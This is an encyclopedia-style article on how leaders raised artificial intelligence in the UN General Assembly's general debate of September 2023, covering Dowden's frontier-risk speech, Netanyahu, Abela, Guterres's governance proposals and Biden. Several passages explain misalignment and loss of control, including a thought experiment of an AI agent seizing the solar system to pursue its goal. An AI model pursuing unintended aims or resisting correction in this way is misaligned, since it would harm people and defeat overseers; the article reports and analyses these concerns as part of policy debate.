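# Artificial intelligence in the UN General Assembly's general debate of September 2023

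## What the general debate is, and how AI came to it in 2023

The general debate is the yearly series of speeches in which each of the United Nations' 193 member states sets out its priorities to the General Assembly. In September 2023, ten months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, dozens of national leaders spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) in the debate. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, spent most of his speech on the subject. President Joe Biden promised to work on it through the UN and with America's competitors, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he would appoint a body of advisers.

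### How the general debate works

The general debate is a series of speeches with no discussion after each one, according to UN Geneva's *What to expect at the United Nations general debate* (2024), although a government that objects to another's remarks can use a right of reply at the end of the day. Brazil speaks first, a custom that goes back at least to 1955 and began because no other state wanted to go first in the early years. The United States speaks second, as the host country. The order of the remaining speakers depends on their rank, geographical balance and their states' preferences. Rank matters a great deal. On the United Nations' *Provisional List of Speakers* (2023), heads of state fill most of the first three days, followed by prime ministers, with ministers and ambassadors at the end of the week. The Holy See, the State of Palestine and the European Union may also speak,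 though they are not members. A red light flashes when a speaker passes the voluntary fifteen-minute limit, but many ignore it and nobody cuts them off.

Guterres speaks before all of them because Article 98 of the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty, requires the Secretary-General to report to the General Assembly each year on the organisation's work. He presents the report at nine o'clock on the first morning, before the debate opens, and the Assembly's president speaks next. His speech is therefore not strictly part of the general debate, but most people who count or collect the speeches include it.

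Delegates do not negotiate or vote in the general debate. Leaders can announce what their own governments will do, as South Korea's president did in 2023 when he said that his country would host a "Global AI Forum". They can also urge other states to act, but their speeches do not oblige those states to do so. Agreements come out of separate meetings held in the same week. The United Nations' *Arrangements for the high-level meetings and the general debate* (2023) provided for a forum on development and a meeting on pandemics, each of which was to end in a negotiated political declaration. None of the high-level meetings in the document's full calendar for that September was about AI.

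The speeches are still useful as a record of what governments want others to hear. In *What Drives the International Development Agenda?*, Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017) analysed the statements from 1970 to 2016 by computer and treated them as evidence of what states prefer on a wide range of issues. But a few sentences from the podium take a government almost no effort, and they do not show what it would fund or give up.

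### The debate of September 2023

The 2023 debate ran from Tuesday 19 to Saturday 23 September and resumed for its final day on Tuesday 26 September. The UN held no debate on Monday because it was Yom Kippur. The Assembly's president, Dennis Francis, counted 189 leaders who spoke, according to Global Issues' *Stopping war, stepping up climate action* (2023).

The official theme was trust, solidarity and faster progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets for 2030 that all member states had adopted in 2015 and that were then at their halfway point. Most leaders chose to talk about subjects other than AI. The UN's communications staff ran the speeches of 178 leaders and ministers through text-analysis software, and UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* reports that climate, development and peace were the top topics worldwide. Eastern European states talked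 most often about the war in Ukraine, while African speakers mentioned Africa itself more than anything else. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Assembly that AI was not an immediate focus for many because the climate crisis was "taking out all of the oxygen".

### What put AI on the agenda

ChatGPT came first, bringing generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) to people who had never used anything like it. Guterres later pointed out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while printed books took more than fifty years to become widely available across Europe.

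On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning from people in the AI field. The signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported over 300 signatories on the day of release, and within a week IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) put the number above 350.

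The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for the methods behind modern AI. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the American congressman Ted Lieu, several researchers at Chinese institutions and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

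The center kept the text short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the gravest risks, and to let them see how many others shared it. Because it is so short, the sentence has no estimate of how likely extinction is, no date and no proposed remedy, so people who disagreed on all three could sign it. It was also very easy to quote, and Dowden read it out to the General Assembly in September.

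Less than two months after the statement, Britain called the first meeting on AI at the Security Council, the UN body responsible for peace and security, for 18 July 2023. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres described himself as "shocked and impressed" by generative AI. He listed many dangers, including deepfakes, cyberattacks and the combination of AI with nuclear weapons. He also told the Council that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and he mentioned his plan for an advisory board. An executive who had left OpenAI for a competitor addressed the same meeting. According to the news agency AP, he attributed "potential threats to international peace, security and global stability" to the unpredictability of AI systems and their possible misuse.

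By September, the UN had heard about AI from its Secretary-General and from the industry, and Britain had taken a lead on the subject there. Governments were also dealing with it at home. Days before Biden spoke in New York, American senators met technology executives and their critics behind closed doors.

### Why Oliver Dowden spoke for Britain

A prime minister would normally have given Britain's speech. The provisional speakers' list of 14 July still had a slot for Britain's head of government on Saturday 23 September, but in August it became known that Rishi Sunak would not go. He blamed "pressures on my diary", according to The Independent's *Sunak defends decision to snub United Nations summit in New York*, and told reporters on the way to the G20 summit in India that he was meeting plenty of foreign leaders elsewhere. He was the first British prime minister to miss the gathering since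 2013, when David Cameron also sent his deputy.

The decision drew criticism at home. More than 100 leaders of aid and development organisations wrote to urge Sunak to attend. Stephanie Draper, who ran Bond, the British network of such organisations, thought the country seemed to have "stepped back from leadership on globally agreed goals". David Lammy, then the opposition's foreign affairs spokesman, called the absence a low point of an "isolationist foreign policy", and his colleague Ed Miliband accused Sunak of damaging Britain's reputation on climate. These complaints were about development, climate and diplomacy in general. Sunak had made AI safety a personal priority and was about to host a summit on it, but his absence left his deputy to present the subject.

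Murphy's *Ukraine, AI and sustainable development to top UK agenda at UN gathering*, published two days before the debate, lists Emmanuel Macron of France, Xi Jinping of China and Vladimir Putin of Russia among the expected absentees, along with Sunak. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United States sent its top leader. Attendance was otherwise high. UN Geneva's *General Debate ends with UN focused on challenges ahead* (2023) gives preliminary figures of 88 heads of state and 42 heads of government. Dowden spoke on Friday 22 September, a day before the slot originally meant for Sunak.

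### How much the leaders talked about AI

Several people have counted the speakers who raised AI, and their figures do not fully agree. AP's figure for 2017 is three. That is consistent with Guterres's recollection, since he told the Assembly in 2023 that only two other leaders had used the term when he brought up AI six years earlier.

The figure for 2022 is five delegations. Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president in 2026, gave it in closing remarks that looked back over four years, Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reports. Five is believable, as the 2022 debate ended about two months before ChatGPT appeared. Diplo, an organisation that trains diplomats and follows digital policy, reviewed that year's speeches, and its summary, Digital Watch's *UNGA 77 in brief*, mentions AI in connection with only two countries. The Philippines wanted legal rules against turning it into a weapon,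 and Rwanda saw uses for it in peacebuilding and counter-terrorism.

AP wrote that "more than 20" speakers raised AI in 2023, while Diplo found it in 39 speeches, the figure given in Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78*. Timing explains part of the gap. AP's story, *AI is on the world’s mind* (2023), was already in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald on 26 September, the last day of the debate, when the Holy See, Nicaragua and Canada all raised AI. But few states speak on the last day, so timing cannot explain most of the difference. AP's figure is also only a minimum, from a reporter writing during the event. Diplo ran transcripts through its own AI system and had experts refine the results, a method that picks up passing remarks.

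Some of those remarks were very short. According to *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection of transcripts on the web forum LessWrong, Canada's ambassador mentioned AI once, in a list of things that worried Canadians, and Somalia's prime minister said one sentence about it.

The two counts also differ on which speeches mentioned AI. AP names Lesotho, Namibia and East Timor among the countries that raised it. Diplo's country-by-country overview, Digital Watch's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023), lists all three only under digital technology more broadly. The overview's AI entries also omit China, whose speaker backed the UN as the "main channel" for agreeing on AI rules. Thirty-nine is the better of the two figures, but it is approximate.

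By 2024 AI was a key topic of the debate, though Just Security still ranked it behind the climate, development, and the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan. In 2026, by Rahman's count, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke raised AI, more than raised climate change or human rights.

| Debate | Speakers who raised AI | Source of the count | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | AP | Guterres's recollection suggests that he was one of the three |
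| 2022 | 5 | Rahman, in Global Issues | Given four years later, with no method |
| 2023 | More than 20 | AP | A minimum, in print by the last day |
| 2023 | 39 | Diplo, in Digital Watch | Software and experts; passing mentions count |
| 2026 | 128 | Rahman, in Global Issues | Out of 194 speakers; no method given |

About one speaker in forty raised AI in 2022, about one in five in 2023, if Diplo is right, and two in three in 2026. These figures are not strictly comparable because they come from three different counters, but the rise is too steep for that to matter much.

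A more serious weakness of counting speakers is that Canada's half-sentence carries as much weight as Dowden's whole speech. Diplo also measured the share of words spoken, which corrects for this. In 2023, digital subjects of every kind, including AI, cybersecurity and internet access, took up 2.51% of all the words. With some 190 speeches, that equals fewer than five of average length. If Dowden's speech was of average length, it made up about a fifth of that total.

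About as many countries raised digital matters in 2023 as in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, but more of them talked about AI. Diplo counted 91 countries and the European Union in 2022. In 2023 it counted 94 speakers, including the Secretary-General, the Holy See and the European Union, which again leaves 91 countries.

In the UN's word analysis of the 2023 speeches, AI was among the most frequent topics for Western Europe, North America and their allies, alongside human rights and behind climate and peace, but not for Africa, Asia, Latin America or Eastern Europe. The Western result may overstate how widely AI was discussed, because the analysis counts repeated words, and in a group of about thirty states a single speech almost entirely about AI could have raised the total considerably.

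## Dowden and Netanyahu: the case for putting the gravest risks first

Dowden and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, both spoke on Friday 22 September and warned that people could lose control of AI. Dowden made a full argument about frontier AI and included a plan for governments, while Netanyahu discussed AI at the end of a speech about the Middle East and proposed nothing specific.

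### Dowden's argument, step by step

Dowden (2023), in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*, began with the subjects other leaders had come to discuss: climate change, the Sustainable Development Goals, migration and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He called them "the issues of the moment" and then turned to AI, "the biggest transformation the world has known". He thought people were getting used to the AI of 2023, but governments needed to prepare for what came next. He therefore focused on frontier AI, the British government's term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day and those about to follow.

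Dowden's starting point was that AI would develop very fast whatever governments did. Companies and countries had entered a "globally competitive race", and the leading companies openly aimed to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every possible way. Some of those working on it thought it was only a few years away. He did not endorse that estimate, but he wanted governments to decide how to respond to the possibility.

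Dowden then told the Assembly that many people argue AI's creators can neither explain why it does what it does nor predict what it will do. The difficulty arises because developers make these models by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the output fits the data, rather than by writing rules. They can read every one of those numbers but can seldom trace a particular answer back to them. Taken literally, the claim about prediction goes too far, because developers can measure how often a model gets a certain kind of question right and expect a similar result next time. But they cannot list in advance everything it might do in situations they never tried.

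Dowden concluded that the main risks would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". He did not define these terms. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to do harm, and he had already given examples: teenagers hacking into bank details, terrorists attacking government systems, criminals deceiving voters with deepfakes, and states suppressing their own people. Misadventure is an accident, for example if a hospital relied on a model that missed a disease in patients unlike those in its training data.

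Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its makers or users intended. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) retells a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Someone asks an AI agent to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and the agent turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on the proof. The agent pursues the goal it was given, but the person who set that goal did not think to specify that they also wanted to stay alive.

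The distinction matters because each risk needs a different remedy. Police can arrest people who misuse AI, and engineers can learn from accidents. Neither remedy would help much against a misaligned system capable enough to resist correction.

### What he wanted governments to do

A company racing its competitors has a reason to pass its own products as safe. Dowden praised the leading companies for their voluntary commitments but insisted they "must not mark their own homework". He also believed only states could reassure the public about the gravest threats to national security. He held up Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team set up that year to test advanced models, as an example. It brought together researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano with the head of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The team was preparing for external red-teaming, in which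 outside specialists try to make a model do something dangerous so that its developers can fix the weakness. Dowden hoped to make the taskforce permanent and offer its expertise abroad.

Red-teaming only partly suits the problem Dowden described. If testers get a model to help with an attack, they have shown that it can be made to do so, but if they fail, they may not have tried the right thing. The less predictable the model is, the less their failure proves. Dowden also did not tell the Assembly what should happen after a model failed a test. He mentioned no licence, penalty or power to block a release.

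Dowden was more specific about when to regulate AI than about what the rules should say. Governments had usually regulated new technologies after the fact, and he wanted them to write the rules for AI while developers were still building it, with advice from companies and academics. He complained that global regulation was falling behind. The European Union was further along than Britain. An AP report on the speech in Newsday (2023) described European rules that set requirements by level of risk, from spam filters at the lowest level to toys that encourage dangerous activities at the highest. AP wrote that the EU had already passed these rules, but the EU did not adopt its AI Act until 2024. Companies including Airbus and Heineken were still urging the EU to reconsider.

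For the summit that Britain was to host in November, Dowden picked out three dangers:

- **Biosecurity.** AI could weaken protection against dangerous germs and toxins, for instance by giving someone with little training the knowledge to make a biological weapon.
- **Cyber attacks.** AI could make more people able to break into computer systems, or make skilled attackers faster.
- **Loss of control.** People might no longer be able to correct or stop an AI system.

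Biological and cyber attacks are forms of misuse, while loss of control would most likely follow from misalignment. The list had no separate entry for misadventure, or for the deepfakes and state repression that Dowden had described as dangers already present. He wanted the summit to reach a common understanding of the "most extreme risks", although it would also discuss how safe AI could serve the public. He thought even a yearly meeting would be too infrequent because the technology moved so quickly.

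### The benefits he promised

Dowden asked governments to give equal attention to AI's opportunities and risks. He said AI could deliver the energy efficiency needed to beat climate change, raise crop yields enough to feed the world, detect diseases and pandemics, improve supply chains, and make businesses and governments more productive. He even claimed that it could improve or solve "every single challenge discussed at this year's General Assembly".

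His own speech contained a counterexample. A few minutes earlier he had named Russia's invasion of Ukraine as one of those challenges and added that "Putin could end this war tomorrow". If so, the war continued because Putin chose to continue it, and better technology would not change that. The claim is more plausible for crops and medicine, where the obstacle is often a lack of knowledge.

Dowden was most excited by the prospect of AI as "a democratising tool, open to everyone". Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave a reason for caution the same day when he pointed out that more than two billion people had no internet access, according to the United Nations' *Weighing Benefits, Risks of Digital Revolution, Speakers in General Assembly Urge Action*.

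### Netanyahu's version

Netanyahu had spoken earlier that Friday. He spent the last six minutes of his 25-minute speech on AI, according to *Netanyahu touts prospects for an agreement with Saudi Arabia*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA. He largely repeated what he had told the businessman Elon Musk in a live-streamed conversation earlier that week.

Dowden stressed how little people understand AI, while Netanyahu, in *PM Netanyahu's Address to the UN General Assembly*, stressed how little time they have to adapt to it. He argued that humanity took centuries to adapt to the agricultural revolution and decades to adapt to the industrial one, but "may have but a few years" to adapt to AI. He warned of disruption to democracy, manipulation of people's minds, lost jobs, more crime and the hacking of the systems modern life depends on. He called the possibility of AI-driven wars on an unimaginable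 scale "even more disturbing". He said that "perhaps" an even greater threat was that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans".

The historical comparison supports some of these worries better than others. Workers and institutions need time to adjust, and faster change gives them less of it. But neither farming nor steam power threatened to take control of people, so the earlier revolutions provide little evidence about Netanyahu's greatest fear. His only support for it was the word "self-taught", which loosely describes the training process that makes AI hard to explain.

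He also did not explain how AI would bring about a war. Balakrishnan explained that autonomous weapons can go into action almost instantly, which leaves leaders far less time to decide how to respond and makes them more likely to act on a mistake. Gaston Browne, the prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, feared that organised gangs, as well as armies, would acquire autonomous weapons, and he urged states to agree on a binding ban on lethal ones by 2026, as the United Nations summary records. Netanyahu called on "the world's leading nations, however competitive" to address the dangers quickly and together, but he did not ask for a treaty.

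Netanyahu addressed that appeal to the "handful of nations" he expected to lead the development of AI, for good or bad, and he counted Israel among them. His expectation is compatible with Dowden's hope that everyone would use AI, because people everywhere can use systems that a few countries build. But those few countries would then make most of the decisions about safety, and Netanyahu offered the rest of the Assembly no part in them.

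Netanyahu also promised great benefits from AI, asking his audience to imagine lives that last decades longer, robots that help care for the elderly, boundless clean energy, and an end to traffic jams and even scarcity. He admitted that it sounded "like a John Lennon song".

### Is there an expert consensus?

Dowden expected some people to dismiss his warnings as sensational or as science fiction. He answered them by citing the extinction statement of May 2023. He admitted that he was no expert, but he called the statement an "expert consensus" and said governments would endanger their citizens by ignoring it.

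The statement is a good answer to the charge of science fiction because pioneers such as Hinton and Bengio signed it, along with the heads of companies building the systems. A wish to advertise powerful products does not explain why university researchers signed, though it may have motivated the company heads.

The petition does not establish the "consensus" Dowden claimed, because it lists only the people who agreed with it and does not show how many others read it and declined. Its few hundred signatories are a small part of a field with many thousands of researchers, and some, such as Ted Lieu, were not AI researchers. LeCun, a pioneer of equal standing, publicly rejected fears of that kind. To show a consensus, Dowden would have needed a survey of the whole field that also counted the people who disagreed.

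Nor did the statement propose any remedy, so even a unanimous field would have left Dowden's programme to be argued on its merits.

He did not need a consensus, though. If a sizeable minority of engineers thought a bridge might collapse, a sensible government would inspect it without waiting for the majority to agree. Testing AI models costs little compared with the harm the signatories had in mind, so serious and well-informed concern is enough to justify it. More expensive measures, such as stopping development altogether, would need stronger evidence.

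### Could anyone hold back the tide?

Some experts had asked for something close to that. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. Dowden almost certainly had this letter in mind, though he did not name it, when he mentioned "the entreaties we saw from some experts earlier in the year". He replied, "I do not believe we can hold back the tide."

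Good evidence supported his view. A company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, and the leading companies did not stop. Musk signed the letter in March and announced his own AI company in July.

But the letter took the race into account by calling for a pause that covered every company and, if necessary, had the force of law. A rule that binds everyone removes much of the disadvantage of stopping. Dowden was speaking to the governments that would have had to agree on such a rule. He believed that they could work together on testing and regulation despite their rivalry, but he did not explain why they could not also work together on speed. He also did not raise three serious objections: that countries give up more by pausing than by testing, that a pause is harder to verify, and that a country gains more by cheating on one.

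His tide metaphor also fits poorly with the statement he quoted, which ranks extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Governments have negotiated limits on nuclear weapons for decades, even though they could not undo their invention.

AI has continued to develop extraordinarily fast, as Dowden predicted. That does not prove a pause was impossible, since AI would also advance quickly if governments never seriously tried to slow it. Supporters of a pause could still support the rest of his plan. Bengio had signed the letter calling for one, and Dowden was proud to have him on the Taskforce.

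### Abela's objection to alarm

Malta's prime minister, Robert Abela, spoke before Dowden that Friday and is the obvious person to cite against both Dowden and Netanyahu. In *Speech by Prime Minister of Malta Robert Abela at the 78th session*, Abela (2023) complained that "lurid media headlines about the 'Machines Taking Over'" spread fear that AI would take jobs and make human effort obsolete. He wanted leaders to harness AI for the public good, "not fear it as a coming catastrophe".

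Reports of Abela's speech emphasised different parts of it. MaltaToday's *Malta calls on Russia to withdraw from Ukraine* put his remarks under a heading about encouraging leaders not to fear AI. The United Nations summary opened its account of the speech with his call for global action. Both reports are accurate. In the full text, he complained about headlines a few sentences before saying, "To make AI a global good, we need global action." He added that the technology was changing so fast that failing to work together "isn't an option".

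Much of Abela's speech was about insecurity, and he turned to AI from mental health, just after saying that fear of the future drives many people's anxiety. He granted that society can seem to have lost control of technology, and that generative AI made this seem "truer than ever". He objected to the effect of frightening stories on people who feel powerless. He gave no reason to think that the dangers Dowden and Netanyahu described were unlikely, and he did not discuss biological weapons, war or extinction.

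Abela and Dowden agreed on more than their tone suggests. Abela warned against trying to "turn the clock back" and against ignoring "the inevitable", which is close to Dowden's point about the tide. Both believed that the right decisions could make AI benefit everyone. They differed mainly in what they wanted governments to consider first. Abela pointed to six Maltese pilot projects, in areas from healthcare to traffic management, while Dowden wanted to start with the worst that could happen.

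### The Millennium Prize forecast

One of Dowden's predictions has already come true. He argued that anyone who thinks people will eventually solve the Millennium Prize Problems, fully understand viruses or explain the smallest particles should also accept that frontier AI will provide "at least some of those answers" sooner, and within our lifetimes. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, six of which were still open when he spoke.

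Only three years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had solved the problem of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents found a case in which the equations break down, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. It dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof while working with the company's model Claude. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, the people who maintain and use Lean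 certified the proof as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of them had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

Few people expected this so soon. Williams notes that expert forecasters had put the chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 at 10%. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Dowden had set himself an easier test, since he allowed a lifetime and required only one answer in any of several sciences. The proofs do not confirm his hopes for physics or the study of viruses.

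It is also unclear how much time AI saved on the Riemann hypothesis. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians, who were still working through it in late November. If the proof is right, people would have had the answer at about the same time without AI.

People who fear a loss of control drew their own conclusion from Alpöge's result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams takes that possibility seriously but thinks it could be completely wrong, because skill in mathematics and coding may not carry over to other work. He suggests that an AI model that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

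## Guterres's case for governing AI through the UN, and how far Biden and others backed it

António Guterres spoke on the morning of Tuesday 19 September, three days before Dowden and Netanyahu. He too warned that AI might escape human control, but he spent longer on the harm digital technology was already doing. He wanted every member state to have a part in the response. Joe Biden, who spoke later that morning, promised to cooperate on AI but did not endorse any of Guterres's proposals.

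### What Guterres argued

Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's address to the General Assembly*, argued that global governance was "stuck in time" because its main institutions still reflected the balance of power in 1945, when many of the countries in the Assembly were colonies. He said that Europe before 1914 had several great powers but no strong institutions to manage their rivalry, and that the result was the First World War. He now feared a "Great Fracture" between rival blocs, with separate economic systems, a divided internet and diverging strategies on AI. Common rules on AI would help to prevent that.

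Guterres raised AI in a passage on human rights. He said generative AI held much promise but might "lead us across a Rubicon and into more danger than we can control". Crossing the Rubicon means passing a point of no return. Guterres gave this warning in Spanish, and the English wording comes from the United Nations' *Address to the General Assembly* (2023). He did not describe the danger further, but turned to dangers that he said "are here". He said the gap in access to digital technology was making inequality worse, AI was spreading hate speech and disinformation on social media, and online surveillance was enabling human rights abuses on a mass scale.

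Of these harms, only the spread of disinformation clearly depends on AI, and it has depended mostly on an older kind, the software social networks had used for years before ChatGPT to choose which posts people see. His list is therefore weak evidence that generative AI will become uncontrollable.

The harms of social media are evidence that governments react too late. In July, Guterres had reminded the Security Council that people built social media to connect with one another, and that others now used it to undermine elections and incite hatred. By September he thought companies and governments were still "far from finding solutions". Having managed a simpler technology so badly, they had good reason to start earlier with AI. "We must move fast and mend things," he told the Assembly, reversing Facebook's old motto, "Move fast and break things".

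### His three proposals

Guterres called most urgently for a Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital technology as a whole. He wanted governments, companies and civil society to shape it together. Sweden and Rwanda were leading the preparations, and member states were to decide on the compact at a summit in September 2024.

Guterres was more cautious about creating a new global body for AI. He said some people had called for one to be considered as a source of information and expertise for member states, and that the UN was ready to host the discussions if governments wanted them. In July he had gone further, welcoming the calls for a new UN body and imagining that it would also "establish and administer" international arrangements for monitoring and governing AI. He did not explain the change, but he may have wanted to avoid getting ahead of the member states, since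 a Secretary-General cannot found an agency without them.

The Washington Times (2023) missed this caution. It reported that a key message of the speech was that leaders should quickly consider an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Guterres had named that agency as one of three examples and recommended none of them.

Guterres could appoint an advisory body on his own authority, and he promised to do so that month and have its recommendations by the end of the year. AP called this timetable "warp speed, by U.N. standards". He launched the body on 26 October, a few weeks late. Its recommendations were to feed into the compact, according to UN News' *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023), so they could reach governments for a decision.

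### What the three models do

Guterres did not explain his three examples to the Assembly. They do very different jobs, and governments would have to do different things to copy each one.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare what material they hold and where. Inspectors visit the sites, take measurements, seal containers, install cameras and compare their findings with the declaration. If a country breaks its commitments, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

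An inspectorate would find AI tools hard to track. Guterres himself had told the Security Council that, unlike nuclear material, they can move around the world "leaving very little trace", and that powerful models were already widely available. Inspectors might do better to track the data centres and specialised chips that developers use to train the largest models, because these are expensive and hard to hide. But this would show only how much computing power a company had, so inspectors would still have to test its models to find out whether they were dangerous.

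The IAEA also inspects some countries much more thoroughly than others. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. Two of those five, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers, so an AI agency that gave them the same privilege would miss most of what it was meant to inspect.

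The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for international flight, from pilots' licences to accident investigations. Governments agree on the standards and put them into national law, and governments, not ICAO, enforce them. A government that departs from a standard must notify ICAO. Countries have a strong reason to comply because other countries can refuse to let their aircraft in.

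For AI, governments might agree on tests that a model must pass before release. Each government would enforce them on companies in its territory and could bar foreign models that had not passed. Software is harder to bar than aircraft, especially once a developer has released a model for anyone to download. Aviation standards also draw on decades of crash investigations, whereas in 2023 no test could show that an advanced AI model was safe.

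The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published studies but does not make rules or do its own research. Its scientists judge how confident people can be in each finding. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later. A similar panel on AI would help countries that have few experts of their own.

Such a panel would be the easiest of the three to set up, since governments would give up no power to it. It also fits the role Guterres described in September, as a source of information and expertise. But the IPCC takes about five to seven years to complete each full round of reports, and ChatGPT was then less than a year old. Climate scientists also publish most of their evidence, while AI companies keep much of theirs private.

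### Biden's 150 words

Biden (2023), in *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, devoted about 150 words to AI. He had just listed the reforms he supported at existing institutions, including the Security Council and the World Bank, and called them "only half of the picture". The other half was forming new partnerships and confronting new challenges, and AI was his first example. He thus treated AI as a matter for cooperation between governments rather than as part of his plans for the UN.

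Biden said that the United States was working with other leaders on rules and policies to make AI technologies "safe before they are released to the public". Taken literally, this would require someone to decide whether a model was safe enough and to have the power to stop its release if it was not. He did not say who that would be. In July, seven American companies had promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, but they kept the final decision on whether to release them.

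Biden also committed to working "through this institution and other international bodies" and directly with other leaders, "including our competitors". He did not rank these routes, so he could have kept his promise by working mostly through the G7, a group of rich democracies, and only a little through the UN.

The most obvious competitor was China, though Biden did not name it in this passage. Later in the speech, he offered to work with China on problems that neither country could solve alone, and said that this was nowhere "more critical" than on climate change. He did not mention AI in that part of the speech.

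Biden mentioned none of Guterres's proposals: the new agency, the advisory body and the compact. He also left out autonomous weapons, although he discussed arms control. Guterres had raised the agency and the advisory body in July, so the White House had had two months to consider them. The omissions do not prove that Biden opposed the proposals, since he may have avoided them because he was undecided. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American, and an agency without American support would have had little influence over them.

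### Three governments that wanted an agency

Spain, South Korea and the Holy See (the government of the Catholic Church) all supported a new international organisation, but they had different ones in mind.

Pedro Sánchez, the Spanish prime minister, was the most confident that an international AI agency would exist. He offered to host "the future international artificial intelligence agency", according to the Government of Spain's *President of the Government's Address to the 78th Session General Debate* (2023), but he did not say what it should do. The UN later chose Valencia to host a smaller institution, its "AI for Humanity Lab", according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Sánchez was still calling the UN "the best option" for a global framework in February 2026, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *Sánchez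 calls in New Delhi for "an inclusive global framework for AI"* (2026).

In *Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol before the 78th Session*, South Korea's president recalled his earlier proposal for a UN organisation to "discuss and set forth rules regarding digital ethics" (Yoon, 2023). He worried most about fake news, which he considered a threat to freedom and the market economy. He planned the Global AI Forum as a step towards the new organisation and also promised to work with the advisory body.

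The Holy See's *Statement by His Excellency Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher* (2023) supported an organisation for the "fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses". This resembles the IAEA's work of spreading nuclear knowledge, but not its inspections. It is also somewhat at odds with Gallagher's warning in the same speech against reforming the UN by multiplying "meetings, speeches, structures or institutions".

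None of these three supporters of an agency asked for inspectors. They showed the least enthusiasm for the model that The Washington Times put first in its report.

### China and the UN as the "main channel"

China gave the UN a larger role than Biden had. In *Build a Community with a Shared Future for Mankind*, Vice-President Han backed the UN as the "main channel" for creating a widely accepted framework, standards and norms for AI. But he did not mention a new agency, and he wanted the UN to act "with full respect for the governance principles and practices of all countries". A government could use that condition to reject any standard that interfered with its own practices, including the online surveillance that Guterres had condemned.

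Other governments were taking the discussion of AI to smaller groups. Japan promoted a process it had started in the G7, India pointed to the work of the G20, and Italy planned to raise the ethics of algorithms when it chaired the G7 in 2024, as Digital Watch notes. Dowden wanted to work with like-minded allies in the UN, the G7 and other groups. China belongs to the G20 but not the G7, so it had an interest in moving the discussion to the UN, where it has many friends among developing countries.

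Germany belongs to both groups, but its chancellor rejected "cooperation only among the like-minded" and argued that only the UN could represent all states as equals (Scholz, 2023, *Speech by Federal Chancellor Olaf Scholz at the 78th General Debate*). He was talking about world politics in general, but his argument also applies to AI. Digital Watch lists Singapore, South Korea, Monaco and Slovenia as supporters of the advisory body.

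### Access and concentrated power

Many speakers worried more about being left without AI than about AI itself. Scholz warned that AI could "cement the division of the world" if only richer countries had access, or if algorithms took account of only part of reality. Indonesia's foreign minister, Retno Marsudi, called access to safe digital technology, including AI, crucial for growth in developing countries.

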